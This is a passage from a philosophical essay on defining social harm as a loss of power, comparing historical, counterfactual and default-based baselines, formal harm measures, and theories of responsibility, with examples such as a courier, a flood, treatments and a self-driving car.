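The historical baseline is the easiest for an outside observer to use, because it only requires comparing the victim's power before and after. But it misses cases in which someone is prevented from gaining power. A girl whose parents keep her out of school can do everything at ten that she could do at six, so by this standard she has lost nothing. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, makes the same objection with a blind patient. If someone stops the surgeon from curing him, he is harmed, although he is only as blind as he was before. Northcott prefers the counterfactual baseline because he thinks harming people means causing them to be worse off, and a cause has to make a difference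 to what would otherwise have happened. Under the counterfactual baseline, both the girl and the patient have lost power, but the observer has to judge what would have happened otherwise.

With the entitlement baseline, the observer would have to settle what rights people have before identifying a harm, as in Raz's account. Some verdicts would also change. Prison would no longer harm a robber who had forfeited his right to liberty, and a drought would harm villagers only if they had a right to water.

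A weaker version replaces rights with what the victim could reasonably expect. Rabenberg rejects this because someone with a terminal illness can reasonably expect only to get worse, but each decline still harms him.

### Pre-emption

The flood creates a problem for the counterfactual baseline. Philosophers call it *pre-emption*, and it arises when one cause acts before another can do the same damage. In Rabenberg's version, Jim breaks a man's arm, but if he hadn't, Joe would have torn it off at the same time. The man is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual baseline the break did not harm him. Rabenberg finds this absurd and thinks it refutes the counterfactual view.

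Northcott thinks the evidence from such cases is weaker than it looks, because people judge them inconsistently. In one case, a hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon, and the receptionist gives it to a new arrival, who falls ill from the drink. If the guest had kept the coupon, the receptionist would have handed over another one. Most people deny that returning the coupon harmed the new arrival. In another case, a loan shark breaks a shop owner's legs just before hired thugs arrive to do it. Most people agree that the loan shark harmed him, although the two cases have the same structure. This is probably because the loan shark intends to do damage and the guest does not, so people may be judging blame instead of harm. Even so, few of us would say that Jim did no harm to the man with the broken arm.

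The 2004 definition offers another solution because it treats a harm as a state, not an event. The state that limits the courier is the lack of a usable bridge. With a usable bridge, she could reach eight villages, so she has suffered a social harm. The flood casts doubt only on whether the council's act made a difference, which is a separate question. The man's broken arm is a harm for the same reason, even if someone else would have injured him had Jim not done so.

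### Failing to benefit

However, comparing a state with its absence counts too many things as harms. The next river has never had a bridge, and one there would let the courier reach still more villages, so by this reasoning she suffers a social harm from the lack of that bridge and of every other unbuilt bridge that would help her.

The counterfactual baseline has a similar problem when applied to acts. If someone could have given the courier a faster van and didn't, the courier has less power than she would otherwise have had, but it seems wrong to say that everyone who keeps such a van harms her.

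Northcott answers that a claim about harm always contains a comparison, even when nobody states it. There is a fact about whether someone suffered harm only once we specify both what happened and the alternative. In his example, he asks a friend to water his plants while he is away, and the friend lets them die. The Queen of England did not water them either, but we blame the plants' death on the friend because we compare what happened with the friend's watering them, not with the Queen's doing so. The same reasoning explains why Mary's failure to send the fax is relevant to John's loss, while a stranger's failure is not. But Mary's promise makes her sending it the relevant alternative, so the choice of comparison brings norms back into the account.

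Rabenberg tries to draw the line differently, by whether the person is left in poor health. In one case, Bob has a cold and will recover today unless someone warms the room, which would keep the germs alive for another day. Rabenberg thinks warming the room harms Bob, even though his cold gets no worse. In a second case, Bob is healthy and has taken a pill that will give him a bodybuilder's physique unless the room gets warmer. Warming the room deprives him of a larger improvement than in the first case, but Rabenberg does not think it harms his health, because his health is still good.

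Rabenberg concludes that a person is harmed if she becomes worse off in some respect than before, or if something prevents her from improving in some respect and so leaves her badly off in it. Rabenberg thus defends part of the historical baseline and adds a rule for people who have little to lose. The account plausibly implies that the girl is harmed, because she remains uneducated, and that the missing second bridge does not harm the courier if eight villages are enough for a courier. But someone has to decide how little power makes a person badly off.

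The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested that the historical view can cover Bob's cold without an extra rule. On her account, Bob is worse off than before because his chance of recovering today has fallen. Rabenberg objects that good chances are not part of well-being, since we want them only for what they lead to. He adds that people who are as well off as possible have no chance of becoming better off, yet they lack nothing.

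These objections no longer apply if harm is a loss of power, because the power to achieve a goal is largely a chance of achieving it. Before someone warmed the room, Bob had a chance of going dancing that evening, and now he has none. But the healthy Bob also loses a chance, perhaps of lifting a piano. So Rabenberg's other objection to Thomson, that she counts every prevented benefit as a harm, still applies.

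Counting future chances as part of a person's power also makes the historical baseline vulnerable to pre-emption. Just before noon, the flood was already on its way, so the courier had no chance of reaching the six villages that evening. If her later chances count, the historical baseline gives the same result as the counterfactual one.

### Comparing with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the counterfactual account into a formula that could guide automated decisions. They compare what an agent did with a *default action*, such as giving a patient a placebo or following standard practice. For an action a in circumstances x that led to outcome y, the harm is

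h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}.

ā is the default action, y\* is an outcome it might have led to, and P is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened. U is the affected person's utility. The sum covers every possible y\*, and "max" excludes outcomes in which the default would have left the person no better off. A matching formula adds up the benefits.

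In their example, a disease kills half of the people who go untreated. A gentle treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the others. A risky treatment cures 80 per cent and kills the rest. If no treatment is the default, survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, then one can find the expected harm as follows:

1. Count the patients who die. After the gentle treatment, 40 out of 100 still have the disease and half of them die, which makes 20. The risky treatment also leaves 20 dead.
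2. Count how many of those 20 would have survived untreated. The answer is none for the gentle treatment, because the disease killed them all. It is ten for the risky one, if it is equally likely to kill people who would have recovered and people who would not.
3. Divide by 100. The expected harm is 0 for the gentle treatment and 0.1 for the risky one.

| Out of 100 patients | Gentle treatment | Risky treatment |
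|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |

Both treatments raise survival from 50 to 80 per cent, and benefit minus harm is 0.3 for each. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between an action and the default. A program that maximizes survival therefore rates the two treatments equally. A program that also subtracts a penalty in proportion to the harm will choose the gentle one, as Richens and colleagues think doctors do.

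Survival rates alone are not enough to calculate the ten deaths, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The calculation also requires a model of how the disease and the treatment affect different patients.

### Comparing with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead compare the outcome with a *default utility*, a level of utility that serves as the standard in the situation. On their definition, an event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

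- **H1.** The actual outcome has a lower utility for the person than the default.
- **H2.** The event, rather than some alternative to it, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

It *strictly* harms the person if it also meets a third condition for the same alternative:

- **H3.** The alternative would not in fact have led to an outcome worse than the actual one.

H2 uses a broader idea of causation than the counterfactual baseline does. To test whether an event was a cause, one imagines the alternative but may keep other facts as they actually were, even those that would have changed.

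Suppose Bob's self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. Bob would need ten seconds to take over, but the car would crash in eight. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. If it had done nothing, it would have hit the stationary car and injured him much more severely. Beckers and colleagues give the collision a utility of 0, the injury from the fence 0.5 and no injury 1, and they take 1 as the default.

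Bob's injury from the fence is worse than the default outcome, so H1 holds. H2 also holds. If we hold fixed the fact that Bob's car did not hit the stationary one and suppose that it did not hit the fence either, Bob would be unhurt, so steering into the fence caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1. H3 fails because, if the car had not steered into the fence, it would in fact have hit the stationary car. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

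Bob claims he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him counts as an alternative, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which alternatives were available, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

The same method works for pre-emption. The flood did not carry the deck away, because the council had already removed it. If we hold fixed that the flood did not carry the deck away, and imagine that the council left it in place, the courier can reach eight villages. The council's act therefore caused her loss, and it harmed her if the default is more than two villages.

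Holding facts fixed can also produce odd results. Beckers and colleagues imagine an officer with two soldiers, one of them a spy who does the opposite of what he is told, so one of them will shoot the victim whatever the officer orders. Saying that an order to shoot caused the death sounds right, but saying that withholding the order caused it sounds much less so, although the two cases have the same causal structure. Beckers and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem about causation in general.

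H1 distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but doesn't, Robin suffers no harm, because having no clubs is the default. If Robin has caddied for him for years and received a set every season, the default may be that he gets one. A missing tip may harm a waiter in the United States, but not in a country where waiters don't expect tips. The default utility can depend on what people expect, even if they have no legal right to it, though Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing it.

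The two theories disagree about whether withholding a gift is harmful when the gift would have prevented a crime. Suppose a robber would have left Robin alone if Robin had been holding a golf club. Batman, who knows nothing about the robber and owes Robin nothing, keeps his golf clubs, and Robin is robbed. For Richens and colleagues, keeping the clubs is the default action, so Batman only failed to benefit Robin. For Beckers and colleagues, Batman harmed Robin, because his decision helped cause the robbery and being robbed is worse than the default. They don't conclude that Batman is to blame, since they use harm as a morally neutral term that also applies to forest fires. The 2004 definition is also morally neutral.

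Beckers and colleagues also object that, under the rival formula, an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If prescribing it is the default, then by the formula the doctor has done no harm. Richens and colleagues can avoid this by making no treatment the default, since they hold that a question about harm is incomplete until someone specifies the comparison. This is Northcott's view in mathematical form, and it leaves the hardest choice, which comparison to use, to whoever asks the question.

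### Power in place of utility

Both theories can measure lost power if one replaces a person's utility with her power. Let U be the number of villages the courier can reach in the evening, and let the default action be leaving the deck in place. If the flood has an even chance of coming, taking up the deck has an expected harm of three villages, half of six. In the evening, the actual harm is either six villages or none, depending on whether the flood came.

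If harm is a loss of power, an act can do harm even if everything turns out well, as with the flat spare tyre. The time of measurement also matters more. Suppose a thief takes Bob's money and a friend later replaces it. Beckers and colleagues find no harm if Bob ends up with the default amount, while Richens and colleagues insist that the theft was still harmful. On the power account, Bob suffered a harm until his friend replaced the money, because he could do less during that time. Northcott treats longer recoveries similarly. In a 1970s television series, a man's legs are shattered, and surgeons give him bionic ones that let him run faster than ever. Whether the accident is a harm or a benefit depends on whether one measures his well-being soon after it or after the operation.

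A more serious difficulty arises if power is the chance of success that an observer would estimate from the statistics. Both treatments then raise every patient's power to survive from 0.5 to 0.8, so neither seems to reduce anyone's power, and the ten additional victims do not count as harmed. They do count if each patient's power depends on their actual constitution, because these victims' chance of survival falls from 1 to 0. The 2004 definition makes harm independent of what people believe, so it needs this second reading. But if nobody can tell in advance which patients will react badly, an outside observer cannot assess each patient's loss as easily as Conte and Paolucci hoped.

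The counterfactual baseline is the best starting point for judging social harm, as long as the observer says what the council could have done instead. The council can answer the claim "You took up the deck, and you could have left it in place." If it replies that the flood would have destroyed the bridge anyway, the observer can still find that removing the deck caused the courier's loss, by holding fixed the fact that the flood did not carry the deck away. Whether a back-up cause reduces the council's responsibility is a separate question.

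### Death

A comparison between two situations needs the agent to exist in both, but an agent who dies exists in only one. The philosopher Matthew Hanser argues that dead people have no level of well-being, not even a neutral one, so nobody can be worse off dead. Northcott replies that we can give death a value of zero. People say that someone would be "better off dead", and happy people want to go on living while some unhappy people welcome death. This suggests that being dead ranks between a good life and a terrible one.

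Assigning a dead person zero power is easier to justify than assigning them zero well-being, because the dead can't do anything. Conte and Paolucci also list life among the things a victim can lose, and Hanser describes death as the loss of certain goods, which he calls "vital" powers. Rabenberg objects that people can lose only what they can exist without, such as a bicycle, and nobody can exist without their vital powers. One can avoid this objection by comparing two possible futures instead of two conditions of the same person. In one future, a woman can do many things over the next ten years, and in the other, she can do nothing in those years because she is dead.

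On a counterfactual baseline, the size of the loss when someone dies depends on the future they would otherwise have had. Northcott points out that if someone dies in an accident at fifty, it is reasonable to compare their death with living another ten years, but not with living forever. If the historical baseline counts only what a person could do the day before they died, a baby's death is a tiny loss of power.

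The measures of power also give different values for death. A dead person has no chance of achieving any goal, so the weighted sum is zero. Empowerment is zero too, but it is also zero for a living person whose choices make no difference. Heitzig and Potham's measure takes a logarithm, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so by that formula any death would be an infinite loss.

### Coming into existence with little power

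Suppose a woman is taking a medicine for two months, and any child she conceives during that time will never be able to walk. If she waits, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. She doesn't wait, and has a daughter who can't walk. On the historical baseline, the daughter has lost nothing, because she had no power before she existed. The counterfactual baseline compares her with how she would otherwise have been, but she would otherwise never have existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. It doesn't arise for the newborn with lead poisoning, because clean water would have left that same baby unharmed.

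Giving non-existence a value of zero makes the problem worse, because the daughter then gained power by being conceived. Under the entitlement baseline, she has less power than she should if every child is entitled to be able to walk, but waiting would not have given her what she was entitled to. The definition by Beckers and colleagues has the same difficulty. Her power may be below the default, but H2 also requires an alternative with a better outcome for her, and waiting would have produced a better outcome only for a different child.

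Institutions can also come into existence this way. Suppose a parliament creates an ombudsman's office but gives it no right to see official documents. The office never had more power, and without the law it would not exist. Other victims are easy to find here, since a stronger law would have protected citizens better, whereas in the daughter's case nobody else has lost the power to walk.

### Difficulties that every comparison shares

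*Harm as negative prudential value* cites death, inherited conditions and non-identity as reasons to stop defining harm by comparison. It also argues that comparative accounts are less neutral than they seem, because deciding whether someone is worse off requires a theory of what makes a life go well. An account based on power has a similar problem, because applying it requires deciding which goals count and how much weight each gets.

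Hanser also objects that comparisons measure only the size of a decline, not how badly off the victim ends up. Northcott answers that a suitable measure of well-being would already show a larger loss for the person who had less. This answer works for some measures of power, such as empowerment. A courier who could reach eight villages and can now reach seven loses about 0.2 bits of empowerment, while one who goes from two villages to one loses a whole bit.

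The paper's alternative is that people suffer harm when they undergo something bad from their own point of view. On this view, a woman who hates being unable to walk has suffered a harm, even if she could never have existed with working legs. The view can also cover harms the victim doesn't know about, such as a vegan unknowingly eating and enjoying a meal containing animal products. But it no longer treats harm as a reduction, and it makes harm depend on what the victim considers bad, so a slave who no longer minds being a slave would once again have suffered no harm.

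## Cases where harm and loss of power seem to come apart

Pain is the clearest example of harm if harm means undergoing something bad from one's own point of view. But it is a problem for the definition of harm as a loss of power, because severe pain doesn't always make it harder for people to achieve their goals. Conversely, a shopkeeper who loses her customers to a better shop has clearly lost power, but we hesitate to say that her competitor harmed her.

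### Five seconds of pain

Suppose a woman is waiting for a bus that is ten minutes away. As a prank, a boy touches her arm with a device that causes five seconds of agony but no injury. She recovers at once, doesn't worry that it will happen again, and catches her bus.

The power she lost while in pain doesn't account for the size of the harm. She did lose the power to do almost anything for five seconds, since nobody in agony can read, plan or hold a conversation. But she would have lost at least as much power if the device had made her black out painlessly for five seconds, and most of us would much rather black out.

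A better reply is that avoiding pain is one of her goals. The boy thwarted it, and since she would otherwise have had a comfortable wait, he also took away her power to achieve it. If the goal's weight increases with the severity of the pain, the definition also gets the size of the harm right. However, people also want to be free of envy, and Conte and Paolucci deny that the pain of envying a successful person is a social harm. If wanting not to suffer is enough to make suffering a social harm, then envy is one too. One could answer that people need to be free of severe pain to pursue any goals, but don't need to be free of mild envy. That is a good reason to count most severe pain as harm, but her five seconds of pain did not interfere with anything she was trying to do.

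The reply also seems to explain the harm backwards. The woman wanted the pain to stop because it was bad, and it would be odd to say it was bad only because she wanted it to stop. *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, a chapter on the ethics of not harming, extends the duty not to harm to sentient animals because they can feel pain and have an "experiential welfare", which doesn't depend on what an animal is trying to achieve. Shiffrin's theory also handles the woman's case more directly, since agony clashes with a person's will whether or not it prevents them from doing anything.

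The prank harmed the woman, but the 2004 definition covers that harm only if we treat what she felt as a failure to achieve a goal. It would be more honest to add that severe pain is a harm even when it reduces nobody's power. The definition would then no longer rest on a single idea, and observers would have to ask about feelings, which Conte and Paolucci hoped to avoid. The addition would not change how the definition applies to firms, or to programs that feel nothing.

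### An insult that nobody else hears

A passer-by tells the shopkeeper that she is ugly. Nobody else hears, and she is annoyed for a minute before she goes back to work. Conte and Paolucci include dignity in their list of losses, but her standing with other people and what she can do haven't changed. Even if we say she had the goal of not being insulted, she never had much power over what strangers say to her.

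She has suffered a small wrong but no harm. She would have been harmed if the passer-by had spoken in front of her customers and some of them had begun to treat her with contempt, because she would have lost part of her reputation. She would also have been harmed if the remark had hurt her as badly as the device hurt the woman at the bus stop. Anyone who counts severe physical pain as a harm in its own right has no obvious reason to exclude equally severe mental pain.

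### The sleeping trespasser

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a trespasser who sleeps in an absent owner's house and leaves no trace. Suppose he gets in with a copied key, and the owner never finds out.

A defender of the definition can reply that control over a house is itself a power. Ripstein, in *Property and Sovereignty*, describes ownership as a kind of authority to tell others what to do with what one owns. The trespasser ignored this authority but did not remove it. The owner could still have ordered him out or sued him, and his visit was a trespass only because she still had the right to decide who sleeps there. She lacked the practical ability to keep him out that night, but she had lacked it ever since he copied the key, and would have lacked it even if he had never used the key.

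The defender could insist that she had a more specific goal, that nobody should sleep in her house without her permission. This goal has failed, and she did have some power over it, since she could have changed the lock. But if goals like this count, every violation of a right becomes a loss of the power to have that right respected. An observer would then have to start from people's rights, as with Raz's account. The clerk who read a stranger's medical file out of curiosity would also have harmed the stranger, although the stranger can still do everything he could before.

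It is better to accept that some wrongs are not harms. The trespasser wronged the owner, but he took only a night's use of a bed she didn't need that night. This creates a problem for Conte and Paolucci's theory, in which agents are socially responsible only for social harms. Suppose a program in an online market reads a competitor's private messages but doesn't use them. Most traders would want the market's operator to demand an explanation, but if the competitor has lost no power, the operator has no grounds under this theory to demand one.

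Trespass law protects an owner's control over property even when nobody suffers a loss, and it may go too far. Oberdiek (2024), in *The Trouble with Trespass*, finds that trespass has fewer exceptions than battery, the legal wrong of unwanted contact with another person's body, so the law protects property more than people. He would remove liability for people who enter someone else's property out of necessity. A hiker who broke a cabin window to escape a blizzard would then not be liable, despite having harmed the owner. Someone who entered the cabin without needing to would still be liable, even if they damaged nothing and harmed no one.

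### Customers, suitors, attackers and patients

A new grocer opens across the street from the shopkeeper and sells better food at lower prices. Half of her customers leave, and she can no longer earn a living. She has lost the power to do so, even though she never controlled where people shopped. That power depended on her customers' willingness to buy, just as her power to restock depended on her suppliers' willingness to lend. If a false rumour had driven away the same customers, she would have been left with the same abilities and resources.

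John Stuart Mill acknowledged in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever wins a contest gains from the wasted effort and disappointment of others. But he held that the losers have no right to be spared this suffering, and that society should interfere only when the winner has used force, fraud or treachery. This is right about the grocer, who has harmed the shopkeeper without wronging her.

Being refused in love is different, because the refusal often takes no power away. If a man proposes to a woman who would never have accepted him, he was already unable to marry her and only learns this from her answer. *What Counts as Harm*, an online essay with a definition close to Conte and Paolucci's, excludes romantic rejection because disappointment does not impair anyone. That is true of this suitor but less true of a woman whose husband leaves her after thirty years. She may lose her home, her friends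 and the help she needs to get about, and so be able to do much less than before, even if he had every right to leave.

Suppose a man attacks his neighbour with a knife, and she twists it out of his hand. He has lost the power to stab her. Calling this a harm to him sounds absurd, but less so if she also breaks his wrist and he cannot work for two months. His lost wages are clearly a harm, even though he brought it on himself. Philosophers commonly say, as Bowen (2025) does, that an attacker who is to blame is *liable* to the harm that others permissibly do to him in self-defence, so they do not wrong him. The neighbour harmed the attacker permissibly, though only slightly if all he lost was the knife.

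In the last case, Conte and Paolucci describe a surgeon who has to remove a patient's leg because the patient will almost certainly die otherwise. The patient can no longer walk as he did, but he has more power overall than he would if he died. They ask whether the surgeon is responsible for the pains that follow and answer "Not quite", because a norm requires her to act in the patient's overall interest. They do not mention whether the patient agreed.

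Consent matters more when the patient has nothing to gain medically. Suppose a healthy man gives a kidney to his sister. He achieves his goal of saving her, and because he can live normally with one kidney, he mostly loses a reserve. The operation still reduces his power to survive a later kidney disease. His consent explains why the surgeon did not wrong him, but it does not remove this loss of power. He has suffered a small harm that he had good reason to accept.

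### Leaving the definition broad

Competition, self-defence and surgery all show that a definition based only on lost power counts many justified losses as harms. One solution is to keep the definition and use a separate theory to decide which harms are wrong. We could then identify a harm before judging whether it was wrong, just as a coroner can establish that a man is dead before anyone decides whether it was murder, an accident or lawful self-defence.

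Conte and Paolucci already take roughly this approach. They exempt agents from responsibility for effects that a norm prescribes, unless the act violates a more important norm. A witness whose testimony leads to a murderer's execution is not responsible for the execution, but a Nazi officer who killed on command is responsible for his victims' deaths. In both cases, the norm affects who is responsible but not whether anyone was harmed.

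The disadvantage is that many ordinary events count as harms. Every price cut harms a rival, and every hire harms the applicant who would otherwise have got the job. An operator could never investigate them all. The word "harm" would also become much less accusatory than usual, though some readers would still take it as an accusation.

### Adding conditions

A second solution is to write exceptions into the definition. *What Counts as Harm* defines harm as "non-consensual degradation of agent's capacity to pursue or maintain valued goals", which excludes surgery and contact sports. According to the essay, this definition separates harm, which is a matter of fact, from injustice, which is a moral judgement, without making any moral assumptions.

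Even when someone clearly said yes, whether the yes counts as consent is at least partly a matter of judgment. A patient may agree to an operation after a doctor has played down the risks, and a father may take a dangerous job because his children are hungry. An observer has to decide how much a person must know, and how free from pressure he must be, before his agreement means that what happens to him is not a harm. The essay also excludes losses whose risk the victim knowingly accepted. The shopkeeper knew when she opened her shop that a competitor or a robber might arrive. If she accepted only the risk of competition, the difference must come from what competitors and robbers are entitled to do.

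Counting only legitimate goals would exclude the attacker's goal of stabbing his neighbour. But this condition requires a theory of legitimacy, and the people who apply it may have a bad one. Secret police who confiscate a printing press could claim they harmed nobody because the owners were using it to spread sedition. The condition also works badly for resources that serve several goals. The attacker could also have used his knife to cut bread, so losing it reduced his power to achieve legitimate goals too.

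Feinberg's experience suggests that adding one such condition leads to adding more. According to Tahzib, Feinberg recognized that some setbacks to people's interests violate no rights, including those they consent to or suffer through legitimate competition. So for the criminal law he defined a harm as "a wrongfully set-back interest". He relied on fifteen maxims to say which setbacks are wrongful. Among other things, they exclude setbacks to wicked or morbid interests, trivial losses, passing disappointments, minor hurts, and losses that normally harmless acts cause to abnormally vulnerable people.

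Tahzib objects that nothing explains why the list includes these fifteen maxims and not others, and prefers to define harm through a complete moral theory. That would give the exceptions a common source. But a Kantian and a libertarian would then find different harms in the same event, and even an inquisitor could claim that a government harms people by failing to save them from damnation. Tahzib would rule out the inquisitor by requiring the moral theory to be minimally plausible, or to respect the reasons that led people to care about harm. Both requirements seem sensible, but checking either one requires moral judgements.

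Keeping consent and legitimacy out of the definition also makes it more useful for deciding who needs help. The man who agreed to lose his leg needs crutches and perhaps a new job, and an attacker with a broken wrist needs a doctor. If the definition implied that they had lost nothing, an observer relying on it would overlook them.

### Counting only what the group wants to avoid

The third solution is to count only socially relevant harms, as defined in the note in the 2004 article. These are harms that the group has an interest in avoiding, because it wants its members fit for their roles and wants only a few agents to bear the burden of restoring them. Conte and Paolucci add that the group also wants to keep the total burden low and discourage the damage, so it demands that those who can prevent a harm do so.

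This explanation of why groups hold anyone responsible fits several of the difficult cases. A town that benefits from cheap food has no interest in protecting a shopkeeper from a better grocer. It also wants its attackers disarmed and wants surgeons to save patients who would otherwise die. The losses in these cases would not be social harms, so the definition would need no list of exceptions.

The condition also looks factual, since an anthropologist could study what a group needs without approving of it. But people in a group seldom agree about its goals, and someone has to decide whether the group's interest is what the majority wants, what the rulers want or what keeps the group in existence. Norms also partly define the roles. In a society that depends on slavery, a slave's role is to work. The group has an interest in mending his broken leg but may have none in his freedom, in which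 case keeping the captive on the farm would do him no socially relevant harm. An observer can report this society's standards accurately, but a definition of harm that relies on those standards shares their faults.

The same thing happens when a group prefers one harm to another. In Conte and Paolucci's example of the unfaithful husband, a friend who says nothing does not have to answer for the wife's lost reputation if the group thinks a broken marriage would be worse. It seems reasonable for the group's preference to decide whether the friend must answer for the loss, but it would be strange if it also decided whether the wife had lost anything.

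The table compares what the three solutions imply.

| Case | Broad definition | Added conditions | Group interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocer takes the shopkeeper's customers | Harm | No harm, if competing was legitimate | No harm, if the group gains from competition |
| Husband leaves after thirty years | Harm, if his wife can do less | No harm, if he was entitled to leave | Depends on how the group values marriage |
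| Neighbour takes the attacker's knife | Harm | No harm, if only the goal of stabbing counts | No harm |
| Brother gives a kidney | Small harm | No harm, if his consent was valid | No harm, if he stays fit for his role |
| Farmer keeps a contented slave | Harm, if the conditions of action count | Harm, unless his contentment counts as consent | Perhaps no harm |
| Roof falls in on a recluse | Harm | Harm | Perhaps no harm |

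The broad definition is the best of the three for Conte and Paolucci's purposes, because an observer can apply it without first settling what people are entitled to do. The note about group interests is still useful for deciding later which harms a group will spend time and money preventing.

### Consequences for the harm principle

These choices matter most where harm is supposed to justify force. Mill's *harm principle* holds that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Conte and Paolucci did not write about the limits of the state, but anyone who uses their definition in Mill's principle needs to know how much coercion it would then permit.

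With the broad definition, the harm principle rules out very little interference. Opening a shop, winning a prize and leaving a husband can all reduce someone else's power, so the principle would not protect any of them. In *The harm principle*, Holtug (2002) raises this problem for any view that counts every negative effect as a harm, because the principle would then fail to protect liberty. He also argues that narrower conceptions of harm, based on the amount or kind of welfare that people lose, do not yield a plausible principle either.

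Mill's principle is less vulnerable than this suggests, because he thought harm was necessary to justify coercion but not always sufficient. Feinberg's version is weaker still. *Harm Principles* explains that for Feinberg, the need to prevent harm to others is always an appropriate reason for legal coercion, but other conditions must also be met, and preventing offence can sometimes be a reason too. On his version, the shopkeeper's loss of power could be a reason to ban the new grocer, though one could reply that the town's gain outweighs it. The grocer's freedom would then depend on that weighing rather than on the principle.

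If harm means *wrongful* loss, the grocer does no harm, but the harm principle becomes much less useful as an argument. Thomas Jefferson defended religious freedom by saying that his neighbour's belief in twenty gods "neither picks my pocket nor breaks my leg". One can put this argument to a persecutor because it starts from something both sides can see. If harm means a violation of someone's rights, Jefferson would first have to show that the belief violates no rights, which is what the persecutor disputes. Tahzib accepts this consequence and concludes that the principle is nearly redundant. On this view, we should argue directly about theories of justice, because talk of harm hides the moral assumptions it depends on.

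The philosopher Anna Folland has replied that many moral principles mention harm without fully defining it. For example, defenders of the principle that doing harm is worse than allowing it rely on clear cases of harm. Tahzib answers that this principle depends mainly on the difference between doing and allowing, which Fiona Woollard, one of its defenders, spent over seventy pages analysing. Tahzib adds that the harm principle depends on the concept of harm in the same way, so its defenders need to analyse harm in similar detail. Tahzib is right, and clear cases like broken legs will not settle disputes about whether competition or refusing to help is harmful.

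Such an account can at least begin with lost power. The neighbour who says there are twenty gods leaves Jefferson able to do everything he could do before, and an observer can establish this without a theory of rights. The principle could then require two separate findings before the state may use force, that an act would reduce someone else's power and that it would wrong them. The grocer reduces the shopkeeper's power without wronging them, while someone who spreads a false rumour about the shopkeeper's debts does both.

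Ripstein's trespasser wrongs the owner without reducing her power, so even this version would not justify stopping him. A defender of the harm principle can say that a general law against trespass prevents harm, because most intruders are less careful and because people who could not rely on the law would have to spend more on locks and guards. That justifies the law, but it makes the owner's complaint depend on what other intruders do. Ripstein thinks that harmless wrongs like this are familiar and that most liberals would want to forbid them. He therefore proposes replacing the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", named after Mill's remark that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds. Anyone who wants to forbid the trespass because of what this man did to this owner must agree with Ripstein at least that preventing harm is not the only good reason for coercion.

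## Responsibility as the power to prevent harm

An observer who finds that someone has lost power must still work out who, if anyone, is responsible. Conte and Paolucci look for whoever could have prevented the loss, rather than whoever caused it.

### From power to accountability

They build their theory by adding conditions:

1. An agent is *responsible* for a state of the world if it can prevent that state.
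2. It is *socially responsible* if it can prevent or reduce the state, and the state is a social harm. This is primary responsibility, which needs no promise or job.
3. It is open to *blame* if it had this power and did not use it.
4. It is *guilty* if it is responsible for the harm and also caused it.
5. It is *accountable* if it has to answer for the harm by giving reasons, repairing the damage or bearing a penalty.

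Suppose a visitor to a museum pokes a painting with his umbrella and tears it. The museum can no longer show the painting, so it has suffered a social harm. The visitor caused the tear and could have avoided it, so he is guilty. A guard saw the umbrella coming but kept chatting to a colleague. She didn't cause the tear, but she could have prevented it, so she is responsible and open to blame. A two-year-old holding the umbrella would have caused the tear without being responsible for it, because a child of that age can't foresee that an umbrella will tear a canvas.

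Responsibility therefore depends on the power to prevent a state that defeats someone's goal (aversive power). The power to bring about such a state (negative power) is not enough. Responsibility also does not require a decision. Conte and Paolucci attribute to Aristotle the view that people are responsible for what follows from their choices, but the guard may never have made a choice about the painting.

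In step 3, Conte and Paolucci distinguish an agent who did not use its power from one whose power was insufficient, and they blame only the first. But an agent whose power was insufficient could not have prevented the harm, so by step 1 it wasn't responsible anyway. The distinction makes more sense if power comes in degrees. A guard who ran towards the umbrella at once, and who usually arrives in time, had a good chance of saving the painting and used it.

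Agents can't resign from primary responsibility. A guard who leaves her job or a driver who hands in his licence loses the responsibilities that came with it, but is still responsible for any harm he or she is able to prevent. Conte and Paolucci think this makes responsibility a better deterrent.

### Who had the power?

Some of the power to prevent harm comes from outside the agent. The museum authorizes its guard to order visitors away from the paintings, which makes her more responsible than anyone else in the room. Social standing also helps, since people take a warning more seriously from someone they know than from a newcomer. Control over dangerous things is another source of this power. If someone injures a bystander with a borrowed gun, the owner is more responsible than other people, because she could have locked it away. An agent's position can also help it foresee harm, as when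 one member of a team is standing where she can see that a colleague is about to make a mistake.

Internal power consists of physical power, like strength and health, and the mental ability to foresee events, reason about them and decide what to do. Mental ability grows as people mature, so teenagers are less responsible than adults for the same harm. It also limits the other tests, because owning a gun makes someone responsible only if she can foresee how others might use it.

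Conte and Paolucci then list factors that reduce or remove responsibility:

- Something stood in the agent's way, or kept it from seeing what was about to happen.
- Another deliberating agent caused the harm, and the first could not have foreseen it. If John lends Mary his car and she crashes, he is not responsible for the injuries unless he had reason to expect a crash, for example because he knew that she had recently had a nervous breakdown.
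- Someone forced the agent to act. A bank cashier who tells an armed robber the combination of the safe is not responsible for having told him.
- A norm required the outcome, as with the surgeon who removes a leg to save a patient's life.

On their account, the first three factors all limit the agent's power to prevent the harm, so they follow from the theory. The last factor does not, because the surgeon could have left the leg alone and is exempt because she was supposed to remove it. Although Conte and Paolucci define responsibility without reference to norms, they need norms to decide who is exempt from it.

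### What John loses when Mary forgets the fax

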